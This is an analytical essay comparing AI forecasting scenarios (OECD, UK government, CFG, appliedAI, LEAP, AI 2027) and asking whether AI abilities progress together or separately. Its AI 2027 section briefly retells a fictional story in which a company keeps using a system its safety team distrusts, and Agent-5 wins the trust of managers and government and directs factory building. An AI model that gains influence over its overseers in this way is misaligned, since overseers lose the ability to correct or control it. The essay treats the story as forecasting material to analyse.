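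Sixty percent of the answers scored at least 7, and success depended little on the length of the task. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length, the fitted curve predicts that it will succeed on 53% of tasks ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues also fitted METR's software data, where the slope was four times as steep and the same increase in length lowers success from 60% to about 34%. They conclude that most text-based work faces a rising tide, and suggest that METR's results differ because its tasks are more clear-cut.

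A flat curve also makes time horizons misleading. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. On the MIT curve, that gain means the tasks that models complete 60% of the time became about 43 times as long. On the steeper curve, they would have become only 2.6 times as long. The study's headline doubling time of 2.7 months is therefore compatible with fairly gradual progress, and the study favors measuring speed by success rates.

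The results by occupation are more direct evidence on whether domains advance separately. Success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair, but newer models improved most groups of occupations by similar amounts. Computing scored only 55.6%, below office support at 63.9%, which is surprising if domains with checkable work advance faster. However, the computing tasks took people about 20 hours on average, compared with about 3 for office support, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words of text. Coding agents may lead partly because they can run their work and correct it.

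Whether such gaps close depends on whether one measures the difference in success rates or the ratio of failure rates. If training improves legal and repair work equally on the logistic scale, and the success rate for legal work rises from 49.8% to 88%, the rate for repair work rises from 69% to about 94%. The gap shrinks from 19 percentage points to 6, but legal work goes from failing 1.6 times as often as repair work to about twice as often. A planner concerned with average output would therefore see convergence, while one concerned with accidents would not.

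The study can't refute Toner, because its design removes most of the causes she names. It leaves out purely physical tasks, supplies all the necessary context in the prompt and includes no adversaries. It does show that differences between kinds of office work are fairly modest once someone has written down the context. This would justify a single track for self-contained text work and separate tracks for jobs that require acting on the world.

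Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of their tasks by 2030 if the trend continues, and they call this an upper bound. But the newest models in their study date from August 2025, and METR has since measured faster growth on software tasks, so a scenario could reasonably use higher rates.

### Observations that would separate the two views

How far the weak domains lag behind the strong ones is better evidence in this dispute than rising scores, which Toner also expects. If computer use was two years behind software in 2025 and is six months behind in 2028, the gap is closing. If it is still two years behind, a scenario should represent the two domains separately, even if both have improved greatly.

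Transfer is harder to observe. The clearest evidence would be a model that does well at messy real-world work after training only on games, code and simulations. Cotra notes that outsiders don't know what companies train on, so they can't tell whether a skill transferred or was trained directly. Keeping new tests secret and recording how models first perform on them, before developers can train for them, would partly solve this. The results would be most informative in domains with scarce data and no automatic checker, such as managing a supplier over several months.

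Cotra also proposed testing whether a small team of engineers could build an agent that reliably did the shopping or planned a wedding, even if it checked everything three times and cost too much to sell. Narayanan said such an agent would be "super convincing", because he expects cost barriers to fall quickly. In 2025 he had seen no sign that extra computing power alone could make agents reliable enough.

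Spending could also help distinguish Epoch AI's "contingent" world from its "deep" one. If robotics and office administration improve only after companies start paying for data and checkers in those fields, the contingent picture fits better. If they improve alongside coding without that investment, a single capability level is easier to defend.

Gaps that close may also reopen. Mowshowitz had thought that models no longer had trouble understanding what users wanted, until the problem returned with GPT-6.2 Astra. A single release may be an accident, but if later models keep losing abilities that earlier ones had, scenario writers will need capability tracks that can fall as well as rise.

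## How scenario sets combine one speed setting with separate ability scores

Hobbs and colleagues wrote the scenarios of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries. The scenarios combine four overall speeds of progress with separate scores for nine abilities, none of which falls below its 2024 level. Separate scores show uneven progress, but abilities vary independently only if one scenario can be ahead of another in some abilities and behind in others.

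### Nine scores at four speeds

Each OECD score runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Metacognition means checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know. Physical manipulation means handling objects, while robotic intelligence means acting independently in natural surroundings, including around people.

| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if progress continues | 2030 if progress accelerates |
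|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Every row stays level or rises from left to right, so each faster scenario is at least as able as every slower one in all nine areas, and the four profiles can be ranked in a single order. The problem-solving score alone identifies the scenario because it is different at each speed (2, 3, 4 or 5). A reader who knows it is 4 can fill in the other eight scores.

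The profiles are still uneven, and the gaps between abilities change between scenarios. Social interaction scores the same as problem solving if progress slows, one point lower if it continues, and the same again if it accelerates.

Hobbs and colleagues deliberately built the main scenarios this way, assuming that the relative rates of progress in different abilities stay roughly in line with current trends. They explain the differences between scenarios mainly by how many obstacles developers overcome. The obstacles, including continual learning, creativity and physical tasks, are much the same in each scenario. The paper's historical comparisons are also with things that a single curve can describe, such as the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960, and the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster and faster.

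The team also treats speed as affecting only when abilities arrive. In the accelerating scenario, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure the team calls relatively arbitrary. A 30% reduction would bring the same abilities in 2027, and a 3% reduction would bring them in 2034.

Whole-number scores hide some differences. If progress slows, creativity, memory, vision and both physical abilities improve by less than a point, so their scores don't change. The categories are also broad. AI is very good at retrieving information and very poor at learning on the job, but both count towards the same score of 3. Coding has no score of its own and falls mostly under problem solving, along with unfamiliar practical problems that AI handles much less well. A scenario in which coding advances much faster than everything else would therefore be hard to recognize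 from these scores.

### Variants that cross

Hobbs and colleagues add two variants to each main scenario to cover the possibility that abilities will improve at different relative rates than they do now.

| Variant | Main scenario | Lang. | Social | Prob. | Creat. | Meta. | Mem. | Vision | Manip. | Robot. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
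| Simple AI Agents | Stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Simple Robots | Slows | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Socially-Limited AI | Slows | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Forgetful AI | Continues | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Digital-Only AI | Continues | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Artificial General Intelligence | Accelerates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
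| Superintelligence | Accelerates | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | 5 | 5 |

Forgetful AI scores one point higher than Digital-Only AI in vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence, but one point lower in social interaction, problem solving and memory, so the two can't be ranked against each other. A warehouse operator might prefer Forgetful AI, while a law firm that wants an assistant to learn its habits might prefer Digital-Only AI. Both sets of scores add up to 30, so a single total would hide these differences.

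Forgetful AI also crosses the main scenario in which progress slows. It is a variant of the scenario in which progress continues, but its social score is lower than the slower scenario's. The four main scenarios and eight variants make 66 possible pairs, of which five cross, each involving at least one variant. Besides the two pairs already mentioned, Narrow Tool crosses Simple AI Agents, and Simple Robots crosses both Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI.

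This ranking test compares vision only with vision and language only with language, so it doesn't depend on whether a point of vision is worth as much as a point of language. The matching totals of 30 do depend on that, so they don't show which future is more advanced. Because the scores are hypothetical, the crossings show which mixtures Hobbs and colleagues found plausible, not how likely they are.

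Apart from Superintelligence, where scores reach the top of the scale, no variant changes any score by more than one point, and none combines the weaknesses of two others. Some scores also change together. In Forgetful AI, poor memory lowers the scores for social interaction and problem solving, because getting to know someone or working through a long problem requires remembering what happened earlier. A writer who scores each ability separately still has to decide which abilities depend on others.

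### What the experts said about moving in tandem

Nine experts in computer science and robotics told the OECD team that they expected different abilities to improve at different rates. They expected rapid progress in maths, programming and structured reasoning, in agents that work in digital environments, in specialist knowledge, and in combining text with images and video. They expected slower progress in robotics, creativity, long-term planning, and open-ended or highly social tasks, though they thought fast progress in these was still plausible.

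The experts' uncertainties are better evidence for separate tracks than different rates of progress, which don't require separate tracks on their own. The experts didn't know whether extending current methods would fix AI's weak memory, whether short-term reasoning skills would carry over to long-term planning, or whether AI would develop a reliable model of the physical world. These questions could have different answers in the same future, so memory might improve greatly while robotics barely improves.

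The main scenarios also don't fully match the experts' expectations. If progress continues, metacognition gains two points and language only one, although the experts put language among the faster abilities and metacognition among the slower ones. This may be partly because metacognition started lower, and a step from 2 to 3 isn't necessarily as hard as a step from 3 to 4. The number of points gained is therefore not a reliable measure of how fast an ability improves.

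### The software projection and METR's latest figure

Besides the scores, Hobbs and colleagues project time horizons for seven kinds of task, using METR's cross-domain estimates. For software, the starting point is GPT-5's horizon, which is 217 minutes in their text but 137 in their table. METR's estimate was 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so the 217 probably comes from joining the 2 and the 17.

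The projections use the correct starting figure, 137 minutes in October 2025. Doubling every seven months gives eight doublings by June 2030, or about 35,000 minutes, which matches the 24-day software horizon projected for mid-2030 if progress continues. Starting from 217 minutes would give 39 days, which the paper would have listed as more than a month. These are 24-hour days, so a 24-day task would take someone working 8 hours a day about 72 working days.

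To see what the scenarios imply for today, one needs the number of doublings, n, after m months:

n = log(1 + m(r − 1)/d) / log r

Here d is the length of the first doubling in months, and r is the ratio of each doubling's length to that of the one before. The value of r is 1.3 if progress slows, 1 if it continues, and 0.9 if it accelerates. When r is 1, n is m/d. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once and then stops growing.

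METR's 27-hour figure for public models came in November 2026, 15 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025. For that month, the OECD scenarios imply these software horizons:

| Scenario | Starting from 137 minutes | Starting from 217 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Progress slows | 8.5 hours | 13.4 hours |
| Progress continues | 10.1 hours | 16.0 hours |
| Progress accelerates | 11.2 hours | 17.7 hours |

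Even with the mistaken starting value, every scenario stays well below 27 hours. With the correct value, the accelerating scenario wouldn't reach 27 hours until about June 2027. Counting from October 2025 instead of August would lower all the projections that change over time and widen the gap to 27 hours.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because METR's November figure comes from a new set of tasks. If these are easier for AI than old tasks that take people the same time, the change would have inflated the horizon. The inflation would have to be 2.4-fold for the corrected figure to fall to the accelerating scenario's level.

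An earlier result suggests that the new tasks aren't the whole explanation. The Government Office for Science cites a METR estimate of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. The continuing and accelerating scenarios both imply about 4 hours for that month. The bottom of METR's wide confidence interval was 5.3 hours, so AI was probably already ahead of the OECD's fastest scenario in software when the paper was published.

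### Which scenario the present resembles

Someone who judged the whole set by software would conclude that progress is accelerating and expect near-human robots by 2030, but they would reach different conclusions if they judged it by other abilities.

AI's maths and physics results from autumn 2026 go beyond the researcher-level reasoning in the OECD's scenario for slowing progress. They fit the scenario for continuing progress, in which AI outclasses experts at many kinds of structured reasoning, and perhaps the one for accelerating progress.

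AI's ability at computer use has clearly passed the level in the stalling scenario, which projects a horizon of three minutes in 2030. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook last updated in August 2026, lists a best score of 73% on OSWorld, compared with 72% for people. OSWorld's tasks are too short to show which of the three faster scenarios fits best.

The four scenarios are still indistinguishable on driving. The first doubling takes about 20 months in all of them, so each implies about three hours by November 2026. Even in mid-2030 they range only from three hours to a day. The speed setting has little effect on an ability that improves slowly, because there isn't time for many doublings.

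Memory and robotics look much less advanced. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science said AI systems lacked a natural way to keep learning from real-world feedback, though they could consult stored notes or be retrained. This is close to the OECD's description of stalled or slowing progress. Today's garment-folding robots fit the slowing scenario, where robots do increasingly complex work but mostly in controlled environments.

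| Ability | Closest OECD scenario in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software | Ahead of the accelerating scenario |
| Maths and physics | Continuing or accelerating |
| Computer use | Faster than stalling |
| Driving | Too early to distinguish |
| Memory and learning | Stalling or slowing |
| Robotics | Slowing |

Two variants each capture part of this, with weak memory in Forgetful AI and weak robots in Digital-Only AI. A system with the lower of the two variants' scores in each area would score 4, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, in the order of the table of variants. The OECD has no such profile. Compared with the main scenario for slowing progress, this system would be better at creativity and metacognition but worse at social interaction.

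The main scenarios could still be right about 2030, because they describe the end of the period and the slower abilities have more than three years to catch up. But a planner who wants to know which scenario is coming true has to check several abilities, because progress in software alone is a misleading guide to the rest.

### One capability score in the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science gives its five scenarios capability scores of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, and an annex describes the abilities at each level. Even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

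| Area | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Beats experts and does tasks that take people days | Far outperforms experts and does tasks that take a month or longer | Has a substantial advantage and pursues goals over any length of time |
| Science | Supports advances | Contributes insights behind major advances | Compresses decades of breakthroughs into years |
| Learning | Adapts a little during use | Improves through stored knowledge and regular retraining | Learns continuously |
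| Dealing with people | Works like a competent assistant on well-defined tasks | Sustains working relationships | Manages lasting social relationships |
| Robots | Do repetitive tasks in controlled settings | Do some real-world tasks, mostly in industry | Do complex tasks in changing settings across many industries |

Every row advances from left to right, so these profiles also fit on one list. Scenarios with the same score have almost identical capability descriptions. The two that score 3, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, differ slightly in timing. AI reaches its level "by 2030" in one and "from 2029 onwards" in the other.

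The office acknowledges in its introduction that progress is uneven and "jagged", and that this complicates "simple linear narratives of progress". In the evidence behind the capability score, it treats continual learning, the physical world and automated AI research as separate uncertainties. It also expects AI to approach human level in some strategically important domains before others. But when it builds the scenarios, it combines these uncertainties into one score, so they can't vary separately.

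The office gives the two scenarios that score 1 the same profile, although progress slows for different reasons. In Slow Burn, the causes are limited computing power, the limits of current AI designs and a shortage of good data for specialized work. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of computing power. A shortage of specialized data ought to hurt AI in medicine or engineering more than in coding, where data are plentiful, while a shortage of computing power could hold back all three. The two scenarios could therefore plausibly have different profiles.

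A single score is reasonable for a set that also varies security, adoption, jobs, international cooperation and who has access to AI, but it is a limitation when a department needs more detail. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the scenarios, all with a capability score of 3 or 5, and treated advanced AI as a given so that it could concentrate on how the health system would use it. That suits questions about governance and dependence on foreign suppliers. But AI diagnosis in hospitals and robots that lift people in care homes depend on different abilities, and none of the three scenarios combines excellent diagnosis with poor robots.

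Departments can add such a case themselves. The office encourages them to write their own versions for particular policy areas, and its annex already describes the domains separately. A department could take software and science from the column for a score of 3 and robots from the column for a score of 1. It would then have to explain why robotics had fallen behind, and check that nothing else in the scenario relied on better robots.

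### Speed bundled with something else

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also uses speed as one of its two main variables. AI progress is either fast or gradual, and development is either centralized or spread among competitors. But in CFG's *The future of AI*, "fast" means that automated research leads to fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, and "gradual" means that progress plateaus and gives way to narrower systems. These definitions tie speed to generality, so neither fits a future with rapid progress in a few narrow fields or one with slow but very broad progress.

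The stories contain more variety than the variables do. In the Plateau scenario, specialized agents for coding and finance succeed while general ones get lost during long tasks. In the Take-off scenario, software engineering makes a major leap in February 2026, a wide range of office work follows in 2027, AI begins to surpass people at persuasion in 2028, and mass production of humanoid robots starts in late 2029. This order has already proved wrong for persuasion, since AI out-persuaded human experts in a study published in June 2026.

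In one CFG scenario, a Chinese company's model is better than its American rival's at software engineering but worse at general reasoning and acting independently, so neither company leads in all three. CFG's speed variable can't represent this difference, so it appears only in the story, which describes the two systems separately.

The appliedAI Institute is more explicit about using speed alone, describing its three projections for the next 36 months as "differentiated solely by the speed of capability progress". Unlike the OECD and the British government, it also assigns them probabilities, which in August 2026 were 5% for Plateau, 50% for Continued Pace and 45% for Accelerated Pace.

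| Area | Plateau | Continued Pace | Accelerated Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Narrow assistance | Tasks with several steps and moderate supervision | Substantial independence from start to finish |
| AI research | Help with coding and routine analysis | Most routine engineering | AI contributes to research that improves AI |
| Robotics | Robots struggle to leave the laboratory | Commercial use at scale | Mass deployment |

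Taken literally, these projections don't cover every possibility, although the institute says they do, because AI could contribute to AI research while robots still struggled outside the laboratory. The claim is true only if each projection includes every outcome that is closest to it overall, and judging which is closest requires deciding how much robotics counts compared with agents.

The odds have the same problem. A bundle of events can't be more likely than its least likely part. If Accelerated Pace requires everything in its column, a 45% chance for the whole implies at least a 45% chance of mass robot deployment within three years. If it requires only a general resemblance, a factory owner can't use the 45% to judge how likely that deployment is.

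This matters because the institute ties some of its advice to particular projections. For example, it recommends contingency plans for severe job losses only for Accelerated Pace. If agents sped up and robots didn't, accountants might need those plans while warehouse workers did not. The institute already collects separate evidence that could help, including scores for coding, computer use and abstract reasoning, but it combines them into one set of odds.

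### A survey with three bundles

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. One question describes AI in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer.

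A respondent who expects rapid progress in coding and slow progress in robotics has no matching option. The institute acknowledges in its instructions that people may expect different speeds for different abilities, but asks them to choose whichever description fits best overall. An expert who expects fast progress in coding and slow progress in robotics could therefore choose "moderate", as could one who expects the reverse, and the results would show them agreeing even though they disagree about both abilities.

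The question asks panelists to predict what share of the panel will choose each description at the end of 2030, rather than the probability of each. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. Early reports presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its wording after readers objected. An expert could be certain that progress would be mixed and still predict 23% for rapid progress, because they expected other panelists to weigh the mixture differently.

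The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that a later wave asked when the rapid scenario would arrive. The question is clear if everything in the scenario arrives at about the same time. But if AI outcompetes every software engineer in 2027 and develops a cure for cancer in 2036, experts who agree on both dates could give answers nine years apart, depending on which part they think matters most.

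The panel avoids these problems when it asks about one ability at a time, as it did in the same wave with a question about METR's time horizon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026 (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). Readers can tell that mathematics moved much faster than the panel expected without deciding whether AI progress as a whole was moderate or rapid.

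## AI 2027: a story in which coding leads and other abilities follow

A single date for the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario makes sense only if very different abilities arrive together. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives a reason to expect something like that. In the story, AI masters coding well before most other work. Automated coding then speeds up AI research, which soon improves every other ability.

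*AI 2027*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as it builds a series of systems called Agent-1 to Agent-5. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project. Unlike the British government, the writers aimed for predictive accuracy. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says of the scenario's format that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when each is unlikely.

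### A dashboard and a ladder

*AI 2027* has a dashboard beside the text that shows AI's level in separate abilities and changes as the reader scrolls. It rates coding on a human scale, with ranges such as amateur and professional, and puts AI at the bottom of the professional range in mid-2025. On the forum LessWrong, one of the scenario's writers explained that this meant a bad professional coder, and was inclined to agree with a reader who thought even that rating was too high.

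The systems in the story have uneven abilities too. Agent-1, which OpenBrain releases in early 2026, knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, but it can't beat video games it hasn't played before. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at building and running experiments, but its "research taste" (its judgement about what to study and which experiments to run) only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company.

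The plot, however, follows a single ladder:

| Rung | Definition | Date in the story | What still lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 | Research taste and large-scale coordination |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 | Fields outside AI research |
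| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | Fields in which it has had no specific training |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 | Robots, which arrive in large numbers in 2028 |

*AI 2027* expresses its uncertainty about this progress mostly as uncertainty about speed. It says the progress it describes in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so a year's progress could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The story's two endings diverge over whether OpenBrain keeps using a system that its safety team distrusts, and neither choice puts robotics or medicine ahead of coding. *AI 2027* therefore gives detailed capability profiles but only one main sequence of them, with dates that can vary.

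### The argument that unevenness is temporary

The link between coding and everything else rests on five premises.

1. AI learns to code before it learns most other work. In footnotes to the scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenBrain gives priority to skills that help AI research, can train on its own large codebases, and can check code automatically.
2. Automated coding speeds up AI research. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, and its algorithms improve four times as quickly as they would without AI.
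3. A company can use automated coders to repair AI's weak skills. OpenBrain's coders quickly build training environments for research taste and teamwork, and its models become good enough at judging work with no clear right answer to train on that as well.
4. AI that surpasses people at AI research soon surpasses them at all other mental work. Agent-4 learns more efficiently than earlier systems, and Agent-5 can teach itself a new field from easily available materials.
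5. Superintelligent AI can make up for its physical weaknesses by directing people. They build factories to its designs, and the factories build robots.

Premises 1 and 2 alone would make AI more uneven, because coding and AI research would improve much faster than other abilities. The other abilities follow only because of premises 3 to 5, in which the writers have less confidence. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the group starts its role-playing exercise in April 2027, just after the first superhuman coder appears, because that is the last moment in the story that feels close to a robust prediction.

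### Judgement and experiments in AI research

AI 2027 accepts much of an obvious objection to premise 2, which is that AI research needs judgement and experiments as well as code. In the story, an enormous workforce of coders yields only a fourfold gain, because experiments still need computing power and each extra coder adds less. In June 2027 the best human researchers no longer write code, but removing people completely would still halve the speed of research. This dependence doesn't last long in the story, however, because research taste catches up about five months after coding.

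Early evidence for premise 2 was weak. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) cites a randomized trial in which METR found that early-2025 AI tools made open-source developers slower. It also cites a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. Even a doubling of coding speed would speed up research as a whole by much less, because staff still have to wait for experiments.

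The evidence was considerably stronger by November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland's team converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which is five months ahead of the story.

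Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. If so, premise 2 could still be true, but AI would account for less of the acceleration and further automation might add less speed. METR's range is also wide enough to allow a lot of disagreement about the size of the effect.

### Whether coding skill carries over

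Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, asks in *Is AI 2027 coming true?* whether rapid progress in coding will lead to full automation of AI research or whether "softer" skills are also needed. Lifland replied in the comments that everyone agrees AI needs skills beyond coding. People disagree about how it would get them. Some expect automated coders to help build the missing skills, as in premise 3. Others expect training on code to improve AI's other research skills directly, though imperfectly, so full automation is close once coding is automated.

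If training on code improves research taste directly, taste should rise along with coding, even before anybody works on it specifically. If companies have to build the missing skills, taste could stay poor for a while and then improve quickly once automated coders start working on it. A low score for taste today is therefore stronger evidence against direct transfer than against the scenario's main argument.

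Premise 4 requires a much larger inference, from AI research to law, medicine, management and every other kind of mental work. Tadepalli mainly objects that METR's findings have no bearing on it. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields. Finding that Anthropic's researchers now work much faster shouldn't change their minds, because they never denied this could happen.

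AI 2027 answers that a superhuman AI researcher would find ways to learn from far less data. That would help with well-documented subjects, since Agent-5 relies on materials it can easily get. It would help less with the unwritten knowledge Toner describes.

Lifland's team now also treats the leap from AI research to other office work as uncertain. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, but they give only a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Under these forecasts, 2027 could end with AI far ahead of people in AI research but behind them in some other office work, a combination that lasts barely a few months in the original story.

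Kokotajlo and Lifland also co-wrote an Asterisk article with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Newman links to it when arguing that the two camps' predictions don't diverge much until "strong AGI" arrives. He originally wrote that they don't diverge at all, but added "much" after Lifland objected that useful evidence would appear earlier. Lifland's version is more useful to a scenario writer because if AI becomes excellent at coding but struggles to generalize to messier work, as Newman thinks the "normal technology" view implies, that should show up well before superintelligence.

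### Politics and robots

Agent-5 has to win the trust of OpenBrain's managers and the US government, but the story deliberately doesn't give it the power to convince anyone of anything. AI 2027 says the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many of the people it deals with already want to trust it. So the plot still works if AI's skill at persuasion falls well short of the ladder's rating for December 2027, which is far above human level.

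Robots lag in the story as well. In 2028, Agent-5 gives workers detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year the new factories produce a million robots a month. AI 2027 supports this pace by citing the conversion of civilian factories during the Second World War, and modern car factories that produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year.

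These comparisons concern how fast factories can make robots once a good design exists. They don't cover the shortage of data on physical work, so premise 5 is more plausible for mass production than for the dexterity robots would need to be worth mass-producing.

### Coding and research taste in the AI Futures Model

The group's later forecasts come from the AI Futures Model, a simulation that models coding and research taste separately. Its first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

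The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call this method's weaknesses huge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one does.

They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers work twice as fast, the remainder is 1. Two doublings raise it to 4, and engineers then work five times as fast. Uplift is closer than a test score to what companies care about, but measuring it relies heavily on people's estimates of their own productivity.

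For the November update, the team kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's evidence of a 1.7-fold speed-up. In the median simulation, AI's research taste in September 2026 equalled that of a median human researcher. In others, its taste was better or worse but the overall speed-up was the same. The model can represent combinations of speed and judgement that a single capability scale can't, at least within AI research. It doesn't represent law, persuasion or robotics in this way, and Tadepalli criticizes it for treating AI that beats experts at everything as just another milestone of AI research.

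The model's dates have moved a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November the whole team expected one in 2027. Even the most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Such a large surprise suggests that the model was missing something, which the team says it hasn't yet identified.

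### The scenario's record by domain

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The separate results varied widely:

| Area | Result in the February review | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark | Well behind: 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85% | Not graded again |
| Coding time horizon | 1.04 times the forecast pace, or 0.66 times that of a mistaken graph published with the story | Not graded again |
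| OpenAI's revenue | Slightly ahead: about $20 billion a year, against $18 billion | Further ahead |
| Company valuations | Behind | About on trend |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | Behind | Five months ahead |
| Hacking | Strong at helping people, but unclear when working alone | Not graded again |
| Help with bioweapons | On track | Not graded again |

The review gave the speed-up of AI research a score of only 17%. Kokotajlo told Newman that the rate of improvement was close to what the group had expected. The score was low mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so progress was measured from a lower starting point.

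The 65% also depends on how the areas are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because computing power is less informative about what AI can do. That choice is sensible, but a single figure for the pace of progress depends on the mix of measures, just as a single capability score does.

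They then used this pace to adjust the forecast dates. At 65% of the forecast speed, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo added in July that the pace looked more like 75%, which would move the transition to roughly August 2027 to December 2028. This method works well if AI progress follows the story's sequence of capability profiles more slowly, but badly if coding, research and revenue are each on a different schedule, because no single adjustment to the dates would fit them all.

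Propaganda is sometimes mistakenly counted among the story's failed predictions. Newman quoted one of the writers acknowledging that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared". Kokotajlo replied that this was about *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario from 2021, and that *AI 2027* depicted hardly any propaganda by mid-2026. The 2021 scenario correctly anticipated step-by-step reasoning in AI models, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Its technical forecasts therefore held up better than its forecast of how AI would affect public opinion, though weak effects don't prove that the AI itself was unpersuasive.

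### Shared errors and separate ones

If forecasters had misjudged only the overall speed of AI, they would have been too high in every domain or too low in every domain. A survey of 421 people makes it possible to check this, because the same people forecast several domains. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. *AI 2027* also forecast scores on four of the five benchmarks:

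| Benchmark | *AI 2027* | Survey median for end of 2025 | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 85% by mid-2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.3 by early 2026 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 85% by early 2026 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 80% by early 2026 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | No forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

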